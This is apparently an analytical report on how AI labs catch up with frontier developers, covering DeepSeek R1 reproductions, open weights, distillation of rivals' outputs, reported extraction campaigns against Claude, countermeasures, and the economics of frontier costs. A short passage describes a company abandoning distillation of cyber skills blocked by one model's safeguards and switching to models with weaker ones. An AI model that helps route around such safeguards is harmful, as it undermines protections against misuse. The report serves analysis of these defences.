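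Later evidence supports two of his other claims. He thought that producing R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap, and eight months later DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000. He also described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older. V3's lag was 9.8 months in the June 2026 calculation from the Artificial Analysis index, near the top of his range.

Amodei's forecast has been less accurate. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models only because this kind of training was new, and spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He expected this to end quickly as companies raised their spending on the training to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But six labs were within ten points of the top of the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, so the number of companies that can make a good reasoning model has not fallen sharply.

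The forecast is more plausible in a weaker form, which is that followers would find it harder to stay as close to the frontier as R1 had come. This is because the lag on the 17 benchmarks discussed earlier has grown since R1's release.

### What others built from the release

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that by 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, a team in Hong Kong had reproduced the basic effect on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8,000 mathematics examples. Given how quickly they finished, they had probably started before R1 came out. Another group, at Berkeley, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on multiplication and a number puzzle called countdown. According to the page for their project, *TinyZero*, repeating the result costs less than $30.

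These projects confirmed that the method worked, on a much smaller scale than DeepSeek's.

| Project | Parameters | Tasks | Reported result or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 3 billion | two kinds of number puzzle | under $30 |
| Best open 7B reproduction, spring 2025 | 7 billion | mathematics | 43% on AIME 2024 |
| R1-Zero | 671 billion | mathematics, code, science, logic | 78% on AIME 2024, about $202,000 after V3 |

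The 43% comes from *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, which reviewed the open reproductions in April 2025. The most complete attempt was Open-R1, in which the American company Hugging Face set out to rebuild every stage of DeepSeek's training in public. Hugging Face also had to assemble its own data, including about 220,000 mathematics problems, because DeepSeek had released the weights and the method but not the training data.

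DeepSeek's early failures show that a small reproduction is not enough to judge how hard the full version is. Its first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Training started to work with models of 32 billion parameters and more. TinyZero probably succeeded with 3 billion because its puzzles were easy enough for a small model to solve some of the time, so there were correct answers to reward through the group scores.

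The written description also left choices open. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications, found that researchers still had much to learn about which learning algorithm and which way of setting rewards worked best. Followers could reproduce the main effect within days and still fall short of the best results.

#### Training small models on R1's answers

Guo and colleagues also trained existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples they had prepared for R1. They used no reinforcement learning on these models, yet the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size that they trained with more than 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning instead scored only 47.0%. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% after training on the examples, three times GPT-4o's result.

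A stronger model's worked solutions can be more useful to a follower than the method that produced them. DeepSeek deliberately gave its solutions to these smaller models. A separate dispute about distillation concerns whether DeepSeek took material from OpenAI, which it denies. Guo and colleagues concluded that going further would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, because somebody has to produce the better solutions first.

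### What open weights give a newcomer

An open-weight model saves newcomers from having to train a base model from scratch. Anyone who downloaded V3-Base got the product of 2.8 million chip hours and all the research behind it, and could spend their own money on the next stage of training. For R1, that stage cost about a twentieth as much as the base model. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model there.

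The R1 download does not include what DeepSeek used to make the model. To train on programming problems, DeepSeek needed tests to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. It collected more than 7,600 problems from two competition websites. The sites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek used an earlier model to write new tests, then checked them against programs already known to be right or wrong. A newcomer with R1's weights would have to repeat this work to extend the training, and would need different checks for each new kind of task.

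R1 improved on V3 far less in software engineering than in mathematics, solving 49% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified compared with V3's 42%. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on real software problems because checking a solution takes a long time. Long software tasks have since become a main area of competition. A developer who copied R1 in early 2025 therefore got a good method for mathematics but still had to build the training environments for these tasks.

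The open-weight releases of 2026 let newcomers start closer to the frontier. CAISI's estimates imply that a newcomer who built on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April began about eight months behind, and one who waited for GLM-5.2 in June began about six months behind. Neither had to pay for training from scratch. But if the second newcomer needs three months for its own training, and the leaders keep improving at the same rate, it must make nine months' worth of progress in those three months to catch up. Open weights make it cheap to reach a level the leaders have already passed, but they do much less to help a newcomer close the remaining gap. Every other newcomer can also download the same weights.

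A newcomer who works this way also depends on other developers continuing to publish. If the best open-weight developers stopped releasing weights, the newcomer would have to start from an increasingly outdated model.

#### Methods flow in both directions

DeepSeek drew heavily on American research. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Google had used this design in 2020. GRPO simplifies PPO, a method OpenAI developed. Two of the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions started from Meta's Llama models.

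Since R1, other researchers have also drawn on DeepSeek's methods. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September 2025 that almost all that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its algorithms.

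The leading labs can read these papers too. Amodei expected American companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency methods that they had not already found, and to spend the savings on better models. In the example at the start of this report, only the follower learned from the leader. If the leader also learns from the follower, a useful publication can speed up both labs without changing the lag between them.

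### How long it took to match GPT-3

GPT-3 is a useful comparison because OpenAI published its method, in a May 2020 paper. Cottier traced what happened over the next two years. DeepMind, Google's research lab in London, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the paper, though he estimated that DeepMind delayed publication by nine months. Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after the paper, was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 and share the result. EleutherAI, an independent research group, had also tried to replicate GPT-3, without success.

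So followers took 23 months to produce an open equivalent of a model whose method was published, and about four months when the method was secret. This is probably mainly because the missing step was much cheaper the second time. In 2020 a follower had to train a very large model from scratch, which took millions of dollars of computing and people who had done similar work. Cottier found that access to computing power held developers back most, followed by expertise. In late 2024 DeepSeek had already built V3 and had a team experienced in reinforcement learning, so it needed only the last $294,000 of training and the experiments that led up to it.

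Cottier found that the richest labs were held back by not realising how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. DeepMind and Google's other AI teams already had the chips, engineers and data to build one. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up the spread of these models.

Published code and other detailed help are more useful to developers with fewer staff. A companion piece, *Publication decisions for large language models*, estimated that releasing GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months on a smaller model and Meta about two weeks on its copy of GPT-3. A developer that has everything else it needs gains most from learning that the approach works.

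### Could DeepSeek have done it first?

R1 is strong evidence for Matching, the claim that rivals soon reach a level the leader has passed. People also cite it as evidence for Advancing, the claim that rivals could push the frontier forward without a leader to learn from. Whether it supports Advancing depends on how much seeing o1 helped DeepSeek.

DeepSeek had ideas of its own. Its researchers introduced GRPO in early 2024, months before o1-preview. Amodei, who had an incentive to play down a competitor, called V3 the real innovation and praised its engineering. He was less impressed by R1, which he thought essentially replicated o1. In the comments on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, LessWrong's copy of the essay, one reader objected that he had passed over R1-Zero, and quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, who considered it "significantly more important than R1". OpenAI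 had not revealed whether o1 learned from human examples of reasoning, so DeepSeek contributed something new by showing that a model could learn to reason without them.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored 7.9%. Qwen2-Math cannot have picked up the skill from o1's answers, because no reasoning model was public when Alibaba trained it. This is good evidence that the method works without copied outputs, but it does not show that DeepSeek would have tried the method on a large scale, or persisted with it, if OpenAI had not already announced success.

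The dates also do not show how much of the work DeepSeek did before o1-preview came out in September 2024. DeepSeek had an R1-type model by December 2024, because it used one in the final training of V3. The gap of at most three and a half months might mean that the work was well under way before o1-preview, but a team with a strong base model and a working algorithm could have done most of the large-scale work afterward. R1-Zero's main run took only 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1's took another 80. DeepSeek's list of failed attempts might have helped to date the work, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the path from GRPO to R1, notes that DeepSeek did not say when those attempts took place relative to R1-Zero.

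Knowing that something works can save a follower a lot of time even if the leader keeps the details secret. Suppose a lab has five promising research directions, each takes three months to test, and only one works. Testing them in random order, the lab will take nine months on average to find the right one. If it learns from a rival's announcement which direction to take, it needs only three. Such an announcement also makes early failures easier to interpret. When DeepSeek's training did nothing for its smaller models, it moved to larger ones, whereas a lab without o1 as an example might reasonably have concluded that the idea was wrong. Whether o1 influenced DeepSeek's decision is unknown, but a lab has much more reason to continue when another has already succeeded.

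The closest thing to a measurement of this effect is Cottier's estimate for GPT-3. He thought that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with size, nobody else would have discovered either for about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Reasoning models may have been closer to discovery than GPT-3 was, since Amodei listed Anthropic and DeepSeek among the companies that had found this kind of training effective by the start of 2025. If six months is still about right, and DeepSeek had again followed four months after the first demonstration, R1 would have appeared in July 2025 instead of January.

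## Training on a rival's outputs

A follower can also learn from a closed model, because anyone who can send it questions can save the answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and the first model is the *teacher* and the second the *student*. Developers routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The dispute is over companies that train competing models on a rival's outputs, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict.

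### How distillation works

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a small example in November 2024. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries an investigation by Reuters, describes what the team did. The usual steps are:

1. Choose the prompts. They largely decide what the student will get better at.
2. Collect the teacher's answers, with its reasoning if possible. The Shanghai team used answers from OpenAI's o1.
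3. Filter the answers. A program can check mathematics and code, and another model can score the rest. The team selected about 5,000 answers, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining text. Given the question and the answer so far, training makes the teacher's next token more likely. The team's student was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

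In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, an American model whose training data and methods are public.

#### Text and probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. The answer shows only the one it picked. Suppose that a teacher is naming the capital of Australia and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. If q is the student's probability for each word, the two ways of learning minimise different quantities:

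- From text: −log q(Canberra)
- From the full probabilities: −[0.90 log q(Canberra) + 0.08 log q(Sydney) + 0.02 log q(Melbourne)]

When a student model is trained on the teacher's full probabilities, a single example teaches it the answer, how much probability to give that answer, and which mistake is most likely. It would need many text answers to the same question to learn as much.

Google researchers introduced the term "knowledge distillation" in 2015 to describe the second method. A rival cannot use that method on a closed model because the developer does not give customers the necessary information, as *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. People now mostly use "distillation" to mean the first method.

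Developers who have the teacher's weights can also use *on-policy* distillation, in which the student writes an answer and is trained on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that this year's leading models use on-policy distillation as well as the older kind. A company that has only a rival's text mostly cannot use the on-policy method.

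#### Why records of long tasks are valuable

Many models can now write a good worked solution to a mathematics problem. It is harder to get a record of a long software task, which contains each command the model gave, what the computer returned, and how the model recovered from failures. In February 2026, Lambert thought that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6's all-round skill at such tasks, and that this made Claude's outputs much more valuable for training other models than they had been. He expected this advantage to shrink within months as other models improved.

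### What the companies have disclosed

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation (The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment. Google also reported an attack that month, with 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

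Anthropic has given the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is one request and its response. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies.

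| Company | February | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million | 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May–July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | – | – | no count |

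All of these are minimum figures for exchanges with Claude. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so they cannot be added together.

The counts and names come from Anthropic, which says it has high confidence in them, partly because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the February and June figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for American export controls on chips.

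The US government has since made the same accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

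Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September the Commerce Ministry said the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Other critics accept that distillation happened but doubt that Anthropic is in a position to complain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries for training. This criticism concerns the fairness of the complaint, not the accuracy of the counts.

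The best evidence from outside the American companies comes from more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents that Reuters reviewed in November. In one paper, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. In another, from February 2026, researchers at the delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. The papers show that Chinese developers train on American outputs and say so openly, but they don't verify Anthropic's counts, and the American models they name are well behind the frontier of 2026.

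### How much of the followers' capability comes from it

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax at a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion, so he thought that much text was enough to improve a model meaningfully. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

On the same assumption, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of that may never have become training text. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help with its AI research and software, and that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

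#### The case that it matters a great deal

Followers are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower that trains on Claude's answers benefits from the computing power Anthropic used to train Claude and produce the answers. It pays for each answer once and can then reuse it as often as it likes.

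Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing this saves. Some of its evidence comes from the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's worked solutions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
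| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but only 69% of its score on graduate-level science. Epoch AI found that a distilled model needed several times less initial training to reach a given science score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score.

The evidence is thinner across a broad range of skills. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it cut the text needed by at most a factor of six. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make computing power go several times further, though probably not ten times. If it goes three times as far, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power performs like a lab with three tenths, which is a large gain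 but leaves most of the disadvantage in place.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim, reporting that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. It also found that the gains can spread to subjects the collected exchanges hardly mention. Anthropic did not publish figures for either result, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gains were. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

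#### The case that it no longer drives the gains

Lambert argues that distillation helps most early on, when a developer teaches a model to reason or introduces it to a new kind of task. Much work remains after that, mostly reinforcement learning, where another model's answers cannot replace attempts by the model being trained. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, a smaller share of a model's ability should come from copied answers.

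Beren (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. He says developers choose distillation because it is much cheaper than paying people to write examples, but that they could manage without it, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. In his experience, the difficult parts are building varied tasks that a model cannot cheat on and checking its answers reliably, and developers have to do both themselves.

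This argument is right about copied answers, but a teacher model can help with reinforcement learning in other ways. According to Anthropic, Z.ai had Claude write tasks, supply solutions and judge its own model's outputs, and Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments. These are the parts Beren calls difficult. Lambert doubts that using a rival's model to grade answers during reinforcement learning helps much, because he considers such grading unreliable and the strongest models too expensive to use that way. He also says that the companies Anthropic accused of this used very few samples. His claim fits DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure better than the totals Anthropic published in September.

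#### What controlled experiments show

The first experiments on copying closed models were discouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Berkeley researchers, tested models of up to 13 billion parameters that had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had picked up its style and hardly improved on tasks that were rare in the training examples. Models trained on R1's outputs did much better two years later, probably because they started from stronger base models and learned from full reasoning instead of short answers.

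Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the benefit more systematically. They trained many pairs of teachers and students, with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results. In simplified form:

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's error in predicting text and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and g depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student. The other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the part after the plus sign shrinks and the student's error approaches the teacher's. In some runs the student did better than its teacher, but the teacher's quality generally limits what copying can achieve.

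The paper reports that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of computing, which is higher for larger students. A developer that can afford enough ordinary training therefore gains nothing from a teacher. Distillation also saves no computing if the developer has to train the teacher first and uses it for only one student. A company that trains on Claude's outputs can save computing because Anthropic has already paid to train Claude.

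Busbridge and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because the student cannot imitate it. In Lambert's experience, too, the best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model, and builders of open models have struggled to use the strongest ones. Access to the leader's newest model may therefore be less useful to a follower than it appears.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a formula using model size and the teacher's test score predicted the student's results about twice as accurately as one using size alone. With a given teacher, enlarging the student removed a constant fraction of the remaining error. A follower with a good teacher therefore still benefits from a bigger model of its own, which it has to pay for.

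Neither experiment reproduces the situation of a company that has only Claude's text. Busbridge and colleagues used small models, gave the student models the teacher's full probabilities, and tested them on predicting ordinary text, not on long software tasks.

The timing of the catch-up also does not show whether distillation was the main cause. On SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 was 5 points ahead of Kimi K3. The gap was smallest more than a year before the largest distillation campaigns Anthropic has reported. If distillation were the main cause, the gap would probably have been smallest in 2026, but earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

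This evidence best fits Toner's Senate testimony that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason they can follow so quickly. Distillation probably reduces the computing they need severalfold for the skills they target and by less for everything else.

### The need for a better teacher

Distillation requires a teacher model that is better than the student at something and that the student's developer can access, so it cannot begin until the teacher exists. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release, so collecting answers can start almost at once, but the follower still has to train and test its own model. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Distillation is therefore good evidence for Matching, but it gives no direct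 support to Advancing, because the leader has to reach each new level first.

The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

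Followers depend less on any one leader than this suggests, because a teacher only has to be better than the student at the task being taught. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used answers from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its model Inkling. American labs also pay specialists in mathematics, medicine and finance to write out solutions for models to learn from, and Beren sees no reason why Chinese labs could not do the same at home. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, mainly for the independent labs.

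A student can also overtake its teacher by training further on its own attempts. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic distilled Opus well. The White House memo said that distilled models do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

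These cases make it difficult to measure a follower's own progress. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that distillation can also give a follower a better starting point for its next models, since AI systems increasingly help with AI research. A follower that lost access to the leader's outputs would keep that benefit, so its progress over the following year might look independent but still be partly due to the leader.

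### Countermeasures and whether they work

Developers try to detect distillation, block the accounts behind it, and make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic has built classifiers that look for the typical pattern, a very large number of similar prompts about a few valuable skills. It shares what it finds with other labs, cloud companies and governments, and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. Claude also now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Lambert's account suggests this should make distillation harder, because answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on.

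The American government has begun to help. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the White House promised in April to share information with AI companies, and that a House committee advanced a bill that would list the responsible foreign companies and authorise sanctions against them. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, also from Just Security, argues that technical defences will never be enough on their own, because a company that gets past them gains a lot and risks almost nothing.

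Anthropic's totals show little sign that these measures have reduced distillation. It counted 16 million exchanges in its February disclosure and about 190 million in its September report. Most of the exchanges in the September count took place from May to July, after Anthropic had announced its defences and the White House had issued its warning. Better detection could explain part of the increase. But when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to other accounts. Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so blocking a company's own accounts would not necessarily stop it from getting Claude's outputs.

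There is better evidence that developers can protect a particular model or skill. In one test that Anthropic observed, a lab made over 12,000 attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning, and the vast majority failed. The lab then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked. Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Withholding a model is probably the most reliable protection, but it means giving up most of the customers who would pay for it. Stricter checks are a milder measure, but Toner warns that they would wrongly flag legitimate users.

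One developer's safeguards can stop a rival from copying skills from a particular model, but the rival can switch to another. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy cyber skills by training on Fable's answers, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards made the answers too poor. Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

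## What it costs to hold a place at the frontier

The argument from fast catch-up holds only if many developers can afford to stay at the frontier, which means paying for one new model after another while the leaders do the same. Economists have long studied the similar question of when companies outside a market can restrain those inside it just by being able to enter.

### The theory of contestable markets

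Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, set out an answer that he had worked out with John Panzar and Robert Willig. In a perfectly contestable market, entry is free and exit costs nothing, which requires three things:

- A newcomer can use the same techniques as the established firms, and customers think its product is as good.
- It can judge whether entry will pay from the prices that those firms charge before it arrives.
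- When it leaves, it gets back what it spent to enter, apart from normal wear and depreciation.

Entry can be free in this sense even if a newcomer has to spend a billion dollars, as long as the established firms face the same cost and the newcomer can recover the money.

Suppose one airline has a route to itself and charges $150 for a seat that costs it $100. A rival can bring in a plane from another route, charge $140 and make $40 a seat. If the first airline then cuts its price to $100, the rival can move the plane elsewhere at no loss. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. An airline that expects it will keep its price near $100 from the start, so even a monopolist earns only a normal profit. A market with few firms and no recent entrants may therefore be working well.

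If frontier AI were a perfectly contestable market, the small number of frontier labs would not count against the argument from fast catch-up. But Baumol meant perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely, if ever, reach it.

### Costs that a loser cannot get back

A *sunk cost* is one that a firm cannot recover when it leaves. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, showed that even a small one can protect an established firm completely. Suppose a monopolist earns $5 billion a year above its running costs. A newcomer could make an equally good product, but would first have to sink $100 million. It expects that if it enters, both firms will cut prices until they only cover running costs. It would then lose whatever it had sunk, whether $100 million or just $1 million, so it stays out and the monopolist's price stays high.

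This result depends on intense price competition after entry. If the two products differ, or if customers want more than the first firm can supply, the newcomer still makes some profit, and only a larger sunk cost will deter it. Stiglitz noted that an airline can easily resell a plane, while most research spending is sunk. He concluded that the theory of contestable markets fits innovative industries particularly badly.

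In Stiglitz's example the cost of entry is fixed. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991) covers sunk costs that competitors themselves push up, such as advertising. As a market grows, better quality or a better-known brand wins more sales, so each firm spends more on quality or advertising. A newcomer has to match that spending, so the number of firms stops growing even if the market does not.

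Senyuta and Žigić (2012), in *Managing Spillovers*, applied this to research and added copying. In their model, N equal firms share a market with total sales S, and each earns S / N² before paying its sunk costs. If the only sunk cost is a fixed entry fee F, firms enter until S / N² = F, so a market 100 times larger has ten times as many firms. If firms can also spend on quality, and rivals benefit from a share s of each firm's quality improvements, then a very large market has room for N firms only if:

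βN[1 + (N − 1)s] ≥ 2(N − 1)²(1 − s)

Here β describes how quickly the cost of better quality rises. With β = 2, the value in their worked example, the condition gives these limits:

| Share of each rival's improvements that a firm gets for free | Most firms that the market can support |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% or more | no limit |

This is the best theoretical support for the idea that fast catch-up opens the frontier to more firms, because enough copying removes the limit on their number. But copying removes the limit partly by making it less worthwhile to invest in quality. If rivals were copying the leading labs that much, those labs should be holding back on research, and there is little sign of this in their spending. Copying is also immediate in the model, while AI developers take months to copy each other. And when Senyuta and Žigić let firms pay to protect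 their knowledge, more copying could lead firms to do so, which brought the limit back. AI labs protect their knowledge in this way when they hide an AI model's reasoning or ban the accounts of suspected copiers.

Sutton tested his theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and these markets are very different from AI. In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, Robinson and Chiang (1996) found that data on advertising and research in other markets supported most of his predictions.

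### What leaders and followers spend

A single training run is a small part of the cost of staying at the frontier, though it gets the most attention. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the final runs behind released models with the rest of what three companies spent on computing for research and development.

| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
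|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. A follower that learns from the leaders what works should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax's spending fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, and with estimates this rough, three companies are too few to confirm or refute it.

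These sums are small compared with those of 2026. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for answering customers' questions, but a developer has to pay for this too if it wants to recover its costs from customers.

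Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing in future. In September, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported commitments of $518 billion, most of which the company cannot cancel. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 is a better guide to what its position costs than its reported net loss. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the operating loss at more than $8 billion. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes after the company's share price rose, and that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

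A company at the frontier can begin to earn its money back. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Followers earn much less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

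### What a company that gives up can recover

The largest sums in AI go to chips and data centres, which are also the easiest to resell. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

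| Cost | What a company can recover if it gives up |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers | A good part, by selling them or renting them out |
| Buildings and power connections | Probably most, while others want data centres |
| Long contracts for computing | Little, unless another company takes them over |
| Experiments and failed runs | Nothing directly, though a buyer may pay for the knowledge |
| The final training run | Whatever the model earns before a better or cheaper one replaces it |
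| Past salaries and electricity | Nothing |

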